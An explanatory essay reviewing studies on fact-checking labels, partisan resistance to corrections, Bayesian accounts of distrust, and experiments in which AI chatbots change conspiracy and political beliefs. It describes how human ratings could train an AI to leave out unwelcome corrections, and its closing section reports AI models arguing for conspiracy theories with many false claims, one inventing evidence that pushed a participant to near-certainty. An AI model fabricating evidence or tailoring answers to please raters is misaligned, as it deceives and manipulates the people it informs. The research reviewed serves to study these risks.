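In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would stop working with independent fact-checkers in the United States, partly because of concern that they were politically biased. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, found that fact-checkers' warning labels affect people who distrust them, so losing the labels could matter for those users too.

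Martel and Rand combined 21 experiments in which a total of 14,133 people in the United States saw true and false news posts. Some participants saw the posts without labels. For others, most of the false posts carried a warning that fact-checkers had found them false. The warnings reduced belief in false posts by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25% (also reported in Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*). Among people with the least trust in fact-checkers, the warnings reduced belief by about 13% and sharing by about 17%.

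Distrust cut the warnings' effect on belief by about half. For example, a warning that lowers a trusting person's belief from 50 to 36 might still lower a distrustful person's from 50 to about 43.

Martel and Rand suggest two reasons why people might heed fact-checkers they say they distrust, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. People may doubt fact-checkers in general but find a particular warning believable. They may also worry about their reputation if they share something that carries a warning. In that case, concern for what others think helps the correction, whereas in Kahan's example of the farmer it works against it. This second explanation applies most naturally to sharing, which other people can see. Among distrustful people, the labels did reduce sharing slightly more than belief, but the difference is too small to settle which explanation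 is right.

A fact-checker who openly supports the other party might provoke more resistance than a general distrust of fact-checkers does. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* with 216 Americans, about half of them liberal and half conservative. Everyone rated the accuracy of six real and six fake political headlines from 1 to 7. A third of the participants saw no warnings. The others saw the same warnings on all the fake headlines, attributed to either a "Blue Fact-Checker" or a "Red Fact-Checker". Before starting, the Blue group read that their fact-checker leaned liberal and often called conservative politicians' statements false, and the Red group read the reverse about theirs.

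| Fake headlines that favoured the participant's own side | Average accuracy rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| No fact-checker | 4.24 |
| Fact-checker from the participant's side | 2.64 |
| Fact-checker from the other side | 2.81 |

An opponent's warning lowered belief in fake headlines almost as much as an ally's. Participants rated real headlines about the same with or without warnings on the fake ones, so the warnings helped them tell the two apart. Conservatives' belief in fake headlines that favoured liberals was lowest when the Blue Fact-Checker debunked them. Lee and colleagues suggest that people find a partisan more credible when the partisan admits something awkward for their own side.

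The experiment had only about 70 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between allies and opponents. The fake headlines were also at least ten months old, and participants rated them immediately. Participants who saw a prominent warning in a seven-minute survey may also have guessed what answer the researchers expected. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people dismiss whatever an opponent tells them. It also differs from what Reinero and colleagues found, which was that an opponent's correction was more likely to move people the wrong way. One possible reason is that even a biased fact-checker's job is to check facts, while the opponents in Reinero and colleagues' experiments were politicians and ordinary Twitter users.

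Other experiments suggest that warnings can have a downside. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested common ways of fighting misinformation, including fact-checking, on about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These methods made people less likely to believe false claims but also more doubtful of true ones.

### Believing the fact and keeping the candidate

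In his speech to the 2016 Republican convention, Donald Trump described a country with rising crime. Nyhan and colleagues used the speech to test whether his supporters would accept a correction during the campaign and whether it would change their opinion of him. They surveyed about 4,200 people in two samples. Some read a news article about the speech, and others read the same article with added FBI figures showing that violent crime had fallen substantially since the early 1990s.

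On a five-point scale, where higher numbers mean a stronger belief that crime had risen, Trump supporters in one sample averaged 4.17 without the figures and 3.31 with them. Their beliefs shifted at least as much as Clinton supporters' did. Yet the correction had no significant effect on how much they liked Trump.

In a second experiment, on the night of the first presidential debate, the researchers corrected Trump's suggestion that Michigan and Ohio were losing jobs. Trump supporters' beliefs moved 0.54 points towards the official figures and Clinton supporters' moved 0.34. Five days later, Trump supporters who had seen the correction were somewhat less likely to say he had won the debate, but just as likely to say they intended to vote for him.

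People who accept a correction but still support their candidate are not necessarily refusing to face its implications, since someone who supports a candidate because of abortion or taxes has little reason to change their vote over a crime statistic. Nyhan and colleagues also looked for a subtler bias, in which Trump supporters would admit that crime had fallen but credit tougher policing and longer sentences. They found no evidence of it.

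Guess and Coppock also found that beliefs moved more than attitudes. Their reports on the death penalty moved belief in deterrence by about a point among both supporters and opponents, but support for the death penalty moved by about 0.7 points among supporters and only about 0.2 among opponents. People can oppose executions for moral reasons whether or not executions deter murder.

More surprisingly, Trump supporters learned from a correction they thought poorly of. They rated the article as less accurate and less fair when it included the FBI figures than when it left them out. They also rated federal crime statistics as less accurate, even as their own beliefs moved towards those statistics. Clinton supporters thought the article was better with the figures.

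These ratings point to a problem for AI training. When developers ask people which of two answers is better, the question is more like asking how fair an article is than whether crime has fallen. If an AI system had written the article and been trained on Trump supporters' ratings, it would have learned to leave out a correction that made those readers' beliefs more accurate. The differences in fairness ratings were modest, about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale, but they went in opposite directions for the two parties, so the effect on training would depend on who did the rating. Asking people to judge a specific claim, as debate experiments do, should avoid part of this problem.

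### Whether the facts were threatening enough

Defenders of the theory of identity-protective cognition can reply that it applies only to the few facts that have become symbols of a group, and that most of these experiments tested other facts. China's share of American debt is not such a symbol, so a Republican can accept the correction to Romney without losing standing among other Republicans. People may also accept a correction on an obscure subject because they don't know enough to argue with it.

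Nyhan and colleagues designed their experiments partly to answer this objection. They chose central claims by a presidential candidate at the height of a campaign. After the correction, some participants read that Paul Manafort, then chairman of Trump's campaign, had publicly rejected the FBI's figures. Others also read that he had suggested the agency could not be trusted because it had not recommended charges against Hillary Clinton.

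Trump supporters still moved towards the facts when a denial followed the correction, but not as far. In one sample, the correction lowered their average by 0.86 points on its own, by 0.55 when Manafort's denial followed, and by 0.52 when the attack on the FBI followed as well. The effect shrank similarly in the other sample. Outside experiments, when a correction hurts a party, someone in that party usually denies it, as when Musk dismissed Grok's answer about political violence. Corrections therefore probably have less effect in the disputes that matter most to a group than in experiments without a denial.

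Claims that Trump won the 2020 election are a better example of a group symbol. In an experiment reported in *Fact-checking Trump's election lies can improve confidence in U.S. elections* (2022), some participants read six corrections of such claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and others read none. The corrections raised confidence in the election among Democrats and independents but did not change it among Republicans. This fits the theory that people protect their group on symbolic issues, and once again there was no backfire. But the researchers measured confidence in the election, not belief in the claims. Republicans may have accepted all six corrections and still distrusted the result, just as Trump's supporters accepted the crime figures and still liked him.

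People who would accept a correction in a survey may never read one outside it. Survey participants have agreed to read what the researchers show them, and some are paid for it. Sides pointed out that people outside such experiments can avoid information they don't want, and that persuasion experiments in natural settings probably find smaller effects. This seriously limits what the experiments can tell us about the public, but it is less of a problem for judges of AI debates, who have to read the arguments before they give a verdict.

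## The case that resistance is distrust of the source

Trump supporters in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment learned from the FBI's figures while trusting them less. Someone with no party to defend could do both, because a surprising statement is evidence about its subject and about the reliability of whoever made it.

On this account, two people can respond differently to the same correction because they trust its source to different degrees, even if neither cares which answer is true. Researchers usually express this idea with Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief given new evidence, and call someone who follows the rule a Bayesian. Real people don't do the arithmetic, but it shows how much an unbiased person would resist a correction.

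### What a single verdict does to belief and trust

Suppose a person thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and an AI system is 50% likely to be reliable, and sees no connection between the two. A reliable system labels false claims false 90% of the time and true claims false 10% of the time. An unreliable system labels claims false half the time, whether or not they are true.

Multiplying the person's two starting beliefs gives the chance of each of the four possibilities before the verdict. Multiplying that by the chance of a "false" verdict in that case gives the last column.

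| Claim | System | Chance before the verdict | Chance of the verdict "false" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Reliable | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| False | Reliable | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| True | Unreliable | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| False | Unreliable | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.38, the overall chance that the person gave to the verdict "false". Once the system has given that verdict, each possibility's new probability is its share of the 0.38:

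belief that the claim is true = (0.04 + 0.20) / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

trust that the system is reliable = (0.04 + 0.09) / 0.38 ≈ 0.34

After the system calls the claim false, the person's belief in the claim falls from 80% to 63%, and their trust in the system falls from 50% to 34%. Trust falls because the person expected a reliable system to call the claim false only 26% of the time and an unreliable one to do so 50% of the time, so the verdict is more typical of an unreliable system. People would doubt a thermometer that showed 30°C in a snowstorm for the same reason.

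A second person also gives the system a 50% chance of being reliable but thinks the claim only 20% likely to be true. The same calculation lowers this person's belief to about 10% and raises their trust to about 60%. The two people trusted the system equally at first but now disagree about how reliable it is, and each trusts it more if it agreed with them. Both followed the rule exactly, even though the result looks like bias. The same process could explain why Trump and Clinton supporters gave opposite ratings to the article with the FBI figures, and it could explain part of the disagreement over Kahan's invented climate scientist. Even unbiased raters could therefore teach an AI system to leave out unwelcome corrections.

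Trust also affects how much a correction changes people's beliefs. If the first person had given the system a 90% chance of being reliable, the verdict would have lowered belief in the claim from 80% to 39%. With a 10% chance, belief would have fallen only to 77%. This fits Martel and Rand's finding that warning labels had less effect on people who distrusted fact-checkers. Müller and Holzinger report the opposite, that fact-checks did worst among people who trust institutions, but they split 45 participants across three treatments and three levels of trust, leaving about five people in each combination.

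Distrust can also build on itself. Suppose the system then rejects two more unrelated claims that the first person thinks 80% likely. The person's belief falls only to 70% for one claim and 74% for the next, and their trust in the system ends at 12%. If all three claims were false, a reliable system has been right each time, yet a person who reasoned correctly from mistaken beliefs now gives its corrections little weight.

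### How distrust could produce backfire

In this example, an unreliable system is useless but not misleading, so a verdict of "false" can weaken a belief or leave it unchanged, but never strengthen it. A Bayesian would believe the claim more strongly after that verdict only if they thought the verdict was more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Someone might think this of a chatbot if they believe its makers built it to hide embarrassing truths.

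*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) applies this kind of reasoning to a 1975 study by Daniel Batson. Batson gave people a story in which church leaders had covered up evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. Less religious readers became less sure of their beliefs, while more religious readers became surer. Batson suggested that believers were overcompensating for a threat. Another possible explanation is that a Christian may expect the world to attack the true faith, so one more attack is mild evidence that the faith is true. With the paper's illustrative probabilities, a believer's confidence rises from 82% to about 87% and a sceptic's falls from 18% to about 14%.

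They also offer an explanation of Lord, Ross and Lepper's death penalty experiment. In it, Alice thinks it 80% likely that executions deter murder and 80% likely that most experts believe they don't. Bob holds the opposite view on both points. Both assume that studies usually reach the right answer when the experts are right. When the experts are wrong, they assume studies are as likely to point one way as the other, because researchers' bias then works against the truth. Alice and Bob each read one study on either side. Conflicting results are more common when the experts are wrong, so both become more confident that the experts are wrong. Because Alice thinks the experts probably reject deterrence and Bob thinks they probably accept it, Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%.

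Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule out that the students reasoned like this. Such cases may not be common. When they assigned random probabilities to models of this kind, opposing beliefs moved further apart in about 5% to 12% of trials. Guess and Coppock's larger death penalty experiment found no general polarization, so there may be little to explain. The argument is more useful for explaining weak responses to corrections, which are common and require only ordinary distrust.

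### Why the usual experiments cannot separate the two

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) write in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that most experiments on political bias use one of two designs. In "Outcome Switching", researchers describe identical methods as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. Kahan's handgun table, with its swapped headings, is an example. In "Party Cues", they attribute identical information to a friendly or an opposing source, as Reinero and colleagues did with tweets.

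Both designs change more than the participant's motives. A Republican usually has other reasons to think an unwelcome conclusion is false, and past statements by a Democrat who corrects them have often seemed wrong to them. A Bayesian with no wish to protect a party would also respond to those differences. Stagnaro and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by controlling for people's prior positions.

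James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar argument about climate change in 2019. They concluded that two explanations fit the evidence equally well: motivated reasoning, and people wanting accurate beliefs but differing about which evidence is credible.

Asking about prior beliefs may not solve the problem, because wishful thinking can shape those too. Suppose the evidence someone has seen justifies a belief of 50%, but they want the claim to be true and treat that wish as evidence favouring it four to one. They start at 80% and drop to 63% after the verdict "false", just like the unbiased person in the table. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that, under a simple model of how motives affect belief, any biased person's beliefs would match those of an unbiased Bayesian with a different prior, whatever evidence they both saw. Differences between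 the parties' responses therefore can't reveal motivated reasoning, and a Bayesian explanation of people's behaviour, such as Jern and colleagues', is not meaningful evidence that they are unbiased.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a different difficulty for the Bayesian account. A Bayesian can't expect their own beliefs to move in a particular direction. In the table's example, the person gave the verdict "false" a 38% chance, which lowers belief to 63%, and the verdict "true" a 62% chance, which would raise it to about 90%. Weighted by those chances, the average is 80%, where the person started. Yet people can often predict how their choices will shift their opinions. A Bayesian who foresees that a year among committed partisans will make them surer of the party's claims should already be surer of them. *Rational Polarization* argues that differences in trust don't remove this problem.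 Dorst still thinks polarization can be rational, but only if rationality doesn't require the standard Bayesian rules. The objection concerns opinions that drift predictably over time, so it doesn't undermine the explanation of how someone responds to a single correction.

### Messages that tell a Bayesian nothing

To detect bias, an experimenter needs a message that would not affect an unbiased person's trust. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler found a way to construct one. He asked Americans questions with numerical answers. For example, he told them that the murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants had to give a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

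A message then told them that the true answer was greater than their guess, or less. It came at random from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants had to estimate the chance that it came from True News. If *p* is a participant's estimate before reading the message, then Bayes' rule gives:

P(True News, given "greater") = (*p* × ½) / (*p* × ½ + (1 − *p*) × ½) = *p*

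Each ½ comes from the participant's own guess. Participants thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below their guess, so they should expect True News to tell them "greater" half the time. Fake News tells them "greater" whenever the answer is lower, which they should also expect half the time. So the message gives them no reason to trust the source more or less. In the earlier example, trust in the AI system fell because the person was 80% sure of the claim. If the person had been 50% sure, the same verdict would have left trust unchanged, and Thaler's method puts every participant at 50%.

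But the politics of the message did affect participants' trust. Among the 987 people who passed the attention checks, those who preferred one party trusted messages that favoured it 9.1 percentage points more than messages that went against it. The effect was clear on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. A preregistered repeat a year later confirmed the main results.

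On political questions, participants trusted false messages about 6 points more than true ones. This can happen if loyalty has already distorted their guesses. A Republican who wants to believe that crime rose under Obama may guess too high, and then only Fake News will report that the answer is higher than the guess.

These results are hard to attribute to distrust, because the participants had no history with either source and the message gave them no reason to doubt it. But the bias is moderate. If it lowered someone's trust in the AI system in the earlier example by the full 9 points, from 50% to 41%, the verdict "false" would lower belief in the claim to 67% instead of 63%, so the correction would keep about three-quarters of its effect.

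Thaler's test also depends on people reporting their true midpoint. Thaler checked for errors of this kind and found that they were unlikely to explain the results. A further limitation is that few real messages tell people only that the truth lies above or below their own guess, as Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*

Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, used a more natural message. They told some people a fact relevant to a political opinion and asked for their opinion. They asked others what their opinion would be if the same fact were true. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their opinions less in response to the real fact than to the hypothetical one, particularly when it was unfavourable. That could be motivated reasoning, since a hypothetical fact doesn't threaten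 anyone. It could also be distrust, because people can doubt a fact that a researcher asserts, but they only have to assume the hypothetical one is true.

### Judging compared with arguing

Little and Nunnari's own test relies on the order of information. A Bayesian who learns two things should end up with the same belief whichever comes first. A motivated reasoner might not, because someone who already knows that their party supports a policy can dismiss arguments against it as they read them, while someone who learns the party's position afterwards has already considered the arguments.

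The researchers recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans and showed them six real ballot measures, including a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. All six had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully be presented as backed by either side. Participants saw the endorsements either before or after a short argument for or against the measure.

An endorsement from their own party influenced how people said they would vote more than twice as much as a favourable argument did. People also rated arguments that agreed with their prior beliefs as more persuasive. A person who sincerely thinks that their party supports better policies would respond in the same way, though many researchers would take both results as signs of bias. The order of the information made no difference, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect.

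In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and assigned participants to argue for or against a measure. Those who learned their side after reading the information were about 7% more likely to support the measure if they had to argue for it than against it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side seems to have affected how people read the information, even though it was assigned at random.

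If this result holds more widely, it is good news for debate as an oversight method, because the judge evaluates arguments rather than making them. Replying angrily to Grok under a post on X is closer to the second experiment. But the first experiment used policies with support in both parties, which are unlikely to be symbols of either group, so it didn't test identity-threatening facts. It also measured support for policies, not belief in facts. And changing the order of new information can't detect a motive that affects only what people believed beforehand.

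Thaler therefore disagrees with Little and Nunnari about how easily partisanship distorts reasoning. This may be because Thaler's messages, unlike real arguments, contained nothing to evaluate, so participants had little except their preferences to go on. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concludes that past research doesn't justify calling partisan motivated reasoning pervasive or inevitable, which is compatible with both sets of results.

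### Answers that people don't believe

Some people who reject a correction in a survey may have accepted it privately. Political scientists call it partisan cheering when people give answers that praise their own party or criticise the other, whether or not they believe them. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) examined whether such answers were sincere.

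Bullock and colleagues offered some participants small payments for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between the parties' answers. They concluded that the gulf in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real", and that people often recognise how little they know. In the same year, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reported that much of the gap came from how people answer surveys rather than from what they believe.

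However, Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, reported on a study in the *American Journal of Political Science* which found that the parties' disagreements about facts appear to be genuine. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because payments only narrowed the gap, and the remaining gap could be real disagreement.

Cheering can make corrections look weaker than they are. A party member who rates a flattering falsehood at 70 after reading a correction may privately put it at 55. Thaler tried to prevent this by rewarding accurate answers with a better chance of a $10 bonus, but the incentive was weak, so his results could still include a little cheering. Under his scoring rule, someone who thought a source had a 50% chance of being True News and answered 60% lost an average of only one point out of 100.

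An insincere answer can damage AI training as much as a sincere mistake, because a reward model is trained on the answers people give, not on what they privately believe. Developers who ask for political judgments without rewarding accuracy may collect many answers that people gave to support their side rather than because they believed them.

### What the explanations mean for the design of a correction

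If people resist because they distrust the source, an AI correction should rely as little as possible on trust in the system. The system can show the original figures or cite an organisation the person already trusts, so that the person can check the claim. A record of answers the person agrees with also helps. In the earlier example, if the system first rejects an unrelated claim that the person already thinks is 80% likely to be false, trust rises from 50% to about 60%. The unwelcome verdict then lowers belief to 59% instead of 63%. Starting with several unwelcome verdicts has the opposite effect.

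More evidence will do less to persuade someone who is protecting their place in a group, because believing it would put that place at risk. It makes more sense to reduce the risk by correcting people in private, not mentioning which party the fact embarrasses, or quoting someone from their own side. Quoting an ally should also work on people who merely distrust the system, so a designer couldn't tell from its success which problem it had solved.

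If most people accept corrections when they see them, as Coppock's theory implies, designers should focus less on tone and more on reaching people and repeating the corrections, since the effects fade within days. If people are giving wrong answers to cheer for their group, the correction may not need to change. Designers should instead reward accurate answers and let people say they don't know.

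## What conversations with AI systems do to such beliefs

A warning label gives little more than a verdict, so its effect depends heavily on whether people trust its source. A conversation can also give people reasons. If someone thinks the moon landings were fake because the flag seems to flutter, a chatbot can explain that a horizontal rod held the flag out and that the flag swung when the astronauts twisted the pole. If the person then asks why the photographs show no stars, the chatbot can answer that too, and it can continue for as long as the person has questions.

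Human experts could do the same, but not for every theory. As Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) point out in *Just the Facts*, any one person knows only a small part of the evidence on the theories that people might bring up. People can also talk to a chatbot in private. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people feared judgement less when they talked to a chatbot. Kahan's farmer could admit a doubt about the climate to a chatbot without the neighbours hearing, though repeating it to them might still do the farmer harm.

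### Conspiracy theories

The best-known test of such conversations is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence behind their belief. An AI model condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory over three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it, while others talked to the model about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again.

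In the two experiments, which included 2,044 believers in conspiracy theories, talking with an AI model about a theory lowered belief in it by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. The conversations also lowered belief in conspiracy theories that had not come up. Ordinary debunking lowers belief only modestly, according to a meta-analysis described in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026). The model seems to have relied on accurate claims. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of them true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

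The sample and effect figures come from corrected data. In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about the paper because the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello and colleagues released the corrected data that September, and the size of the effect hardly changed. Brendan Nyhan, who co-wrote the early study of backfire, said he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

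Participants could name any theory, so the average mixes beliefs that matter to a group with beliefs a person could drop without friends noticing. By itself, the average is good evidence that people give up prior beliefs, but weaker evidence that they do so when the facts threaten their identity.

### What the facts contribute

The effect could come from the evidence, the pleasant back-and-forth, or people's respect for a machine they consider neutral. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The 1,290 participants started with an average belief rating of about 82.

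| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

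Only the version without facts clearly differed from the standard one. The other versions may not be equally effective, though, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the standard effect. In the version without facts, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied more on stories, metaphors and appeals to empathy. The 3.8-point fall in that version may not all be due to persuasion, because people in a second experiment who discussed cats and dogs, or another unrelated topic, lowered their ratings by 1.4 points.

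The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, also tested whether the conversation was necessary. A full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message written for that person lowered it by 11.8. The back-and-forth may add something, but most of the effect comes from the first reply. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, on controversial political issues, interactive messages and messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

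Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that conversations with AI worked better on people who trusted AI more, but still lowered belief by nearly 11 points among those with fairly low trust. In an experiment with 955 people, the model also changed minds when researchers presented it as a human expert (*AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*). The account based on distrust is therefore partly right, but trust seems to matter less when the AI gives specific evidence.

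These are large effects for a short conversation, but most people who held the beliefs still held them afterwards. Among people who started above 50 and had the full conversation with GPT-5.2, 23% ended below 50. Most of the group would still have given the wrong answer if asked whether the claim was true or false.

### Beliefs that friends or a party share

In the second experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants how many people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. They found no clear sign that agreement among friends and family protected a belief. In the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed most, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, compared with about 13 points more across all participants.

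That comparison does not rule out a sizable group effect. The best estimate is that the conversation lowers belief 6.5 points less when everyone close to a person agrees with the theory than when nobody does. The uncertainty runs from 19 points less to 6 points more, so agreement among friends could have no effect or could cancel most of the conversation's benefit. The conversation also lowered belief somewhat less among people who considered the theory very important to their view of the world (9.8 points against 14.7), but this difference could be due to chance. These results may not apply to a party known for denying a fact, which is a different kind of group from a family that shares a theory about Area 51.

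Claims that Trump won the 2020 election are a harder test, because they are a symbol of a party. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. An AI system asked participants for their own version of the claims and argued against it. Their confidence in the claims fell more than that of people who had an unrelated conversation or only read that the claim was wrong. Confidence fell most among the strongest deniers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the most committed members resisted most, although their confidence also had further to fall.

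Some of the Republicans talked to a system that tailored its arguments to their values, and others to one that tailored its arguments to information about their particular claim. The effects of the two versions did not differ significantly. If a fact mainly threatens people's place in a group, appealing to their values should help more, because they learn that people like them can accept the fact.

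The earlier experiment with PolitiFact's six corrections did not change Republicans' confidence in the election, perhaps because they needed more evidence. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes an experiment that gave Republicans a large volume of balanced facts about elections. The facts lastingly increased both their general confidence in elections and their belief that the 2020 and 2024 elections had been free of widespread fraud.

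Another experiment dealt with conspiracy theories about an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024. Some Democrats thought it was staged, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. According to *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, a five-turn conversation with a language model lowered these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average). After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had had the conversation were half as likely as others to believe conspiracy theories about it.

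The full conversation in the second experiment of *Just the Facts* had an effect of 0.88 standard deviations, more than twice as large. Party loyalty may explain the difference, but there are other possible explanations. Few facts were available so soon after the shooting, and some people in the comparison group had read a fact sheet, which may have lowered their belief too. An analysis of the conversations found that the AI often encouraged caution and critical thinking instead of only rebutting claims.

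Religious and ethnic hostility might also protect a belief from correction. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested conversations about theories rooted deeply in such hostility. The conversations durably lowered belief in the theories and made participants more favourable towards Jews, according to a summary from ADL, which supported the study. But people can believe such a theory without their friends expecting them to.

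The evidence on science is thinner, even though climate change is Kahan's main example. According to *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, Hornsey and colleagues (2025) reported that language models can reduce scepticism about science. Such scepticism isn't always tied to a group, since someone can doubt a finding for purely personal reasons. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) asked American adults to check climate claims with ChatGPT. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible than the others did, but the others may still have learned from them, as Trump supporters did from the FBI figures.

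The experiments on elections and the assassination attempt suggest that conversations with AI change beliefs that a party shares, though perhaps less than they change other beliefs. No experiment here randomly assigned people to beliefs that were or weren't tied to a group, so comparing the two kinds of belief also means comparing different topics and different people.

### Voters and political opinions

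A preference for a candidate is closely tied to a party, but evidence can't show it to be false. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether AI could change such preferences. Before the 2024 American election, they randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the chatbot supporting Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The scale ran to 100, and video advertisements usually have a much smaller effect, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

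The chatbots mostly used facts and evidence rather than psychological tricks, although some of their claims were wrong. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This makes the result a stronger test of group loyalty, because a Trump voter had good reason to be on guard. The shift is still small, and few people who move by four points will change their vote.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports another experiment, in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4 about issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. When GPT-4 argued against their views, they became less confident in them, and the effect lasted up to 21 days. They did not become more confident when it argued for their views. People who hold a view have probably heard the best arguments for it already, and those who are very confident have little room to become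 more so.

Many of these opinions are linked to a political party, so the experiment is further evidence against the idea that people hold their views more firmly when someone attacks their side. It is weaker evidence that such conversations make beliefs more accurate, because the conversations could also weaken true beliefs, and people can lose confidence in an opinion without accepting a correction.

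People can also shift their views while defending them. Zhu and colleagues asked some participants to defend their own side against a chatbot on issues such as postal voting and oil drilling. These participants moved further towards the other side than people who wrote an essay for their own side without AI. Calling the exchange a debate rather than a discussion made no significant difference to these participants. Little and Nunnari had found that having a side to argue for can bias how people interpret evidence. The chatbot's arguments may have outweighed any such bias, though only 58 people wrote essays of either kind.

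Outside experiments, people rarely sit down to hear the case against their opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. It shifted views by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

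People seldom ask for corrections, and with the public this may be a bigger difficulty than people rejecting them. Users might even avoid a chatbot that often challenged them. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) warns that conversations that go against partisans' expectations may also go against what they want from a chatbot. Paid judges can't avoid the arguments, so for them the effect of one deliberate conversation is the better guide.

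### Arguing for the falsehood

If people change their minds because of good evidence, an AI system should be better at talking them out of a false conspiracy theory than into one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with an AI system randomly assigned to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

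| AI system | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of false claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
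| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

With standard GPT-4o, the two effects were about the same size. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o invented evidence for the theory, and by the end of the conversation the participant was 99% sure.

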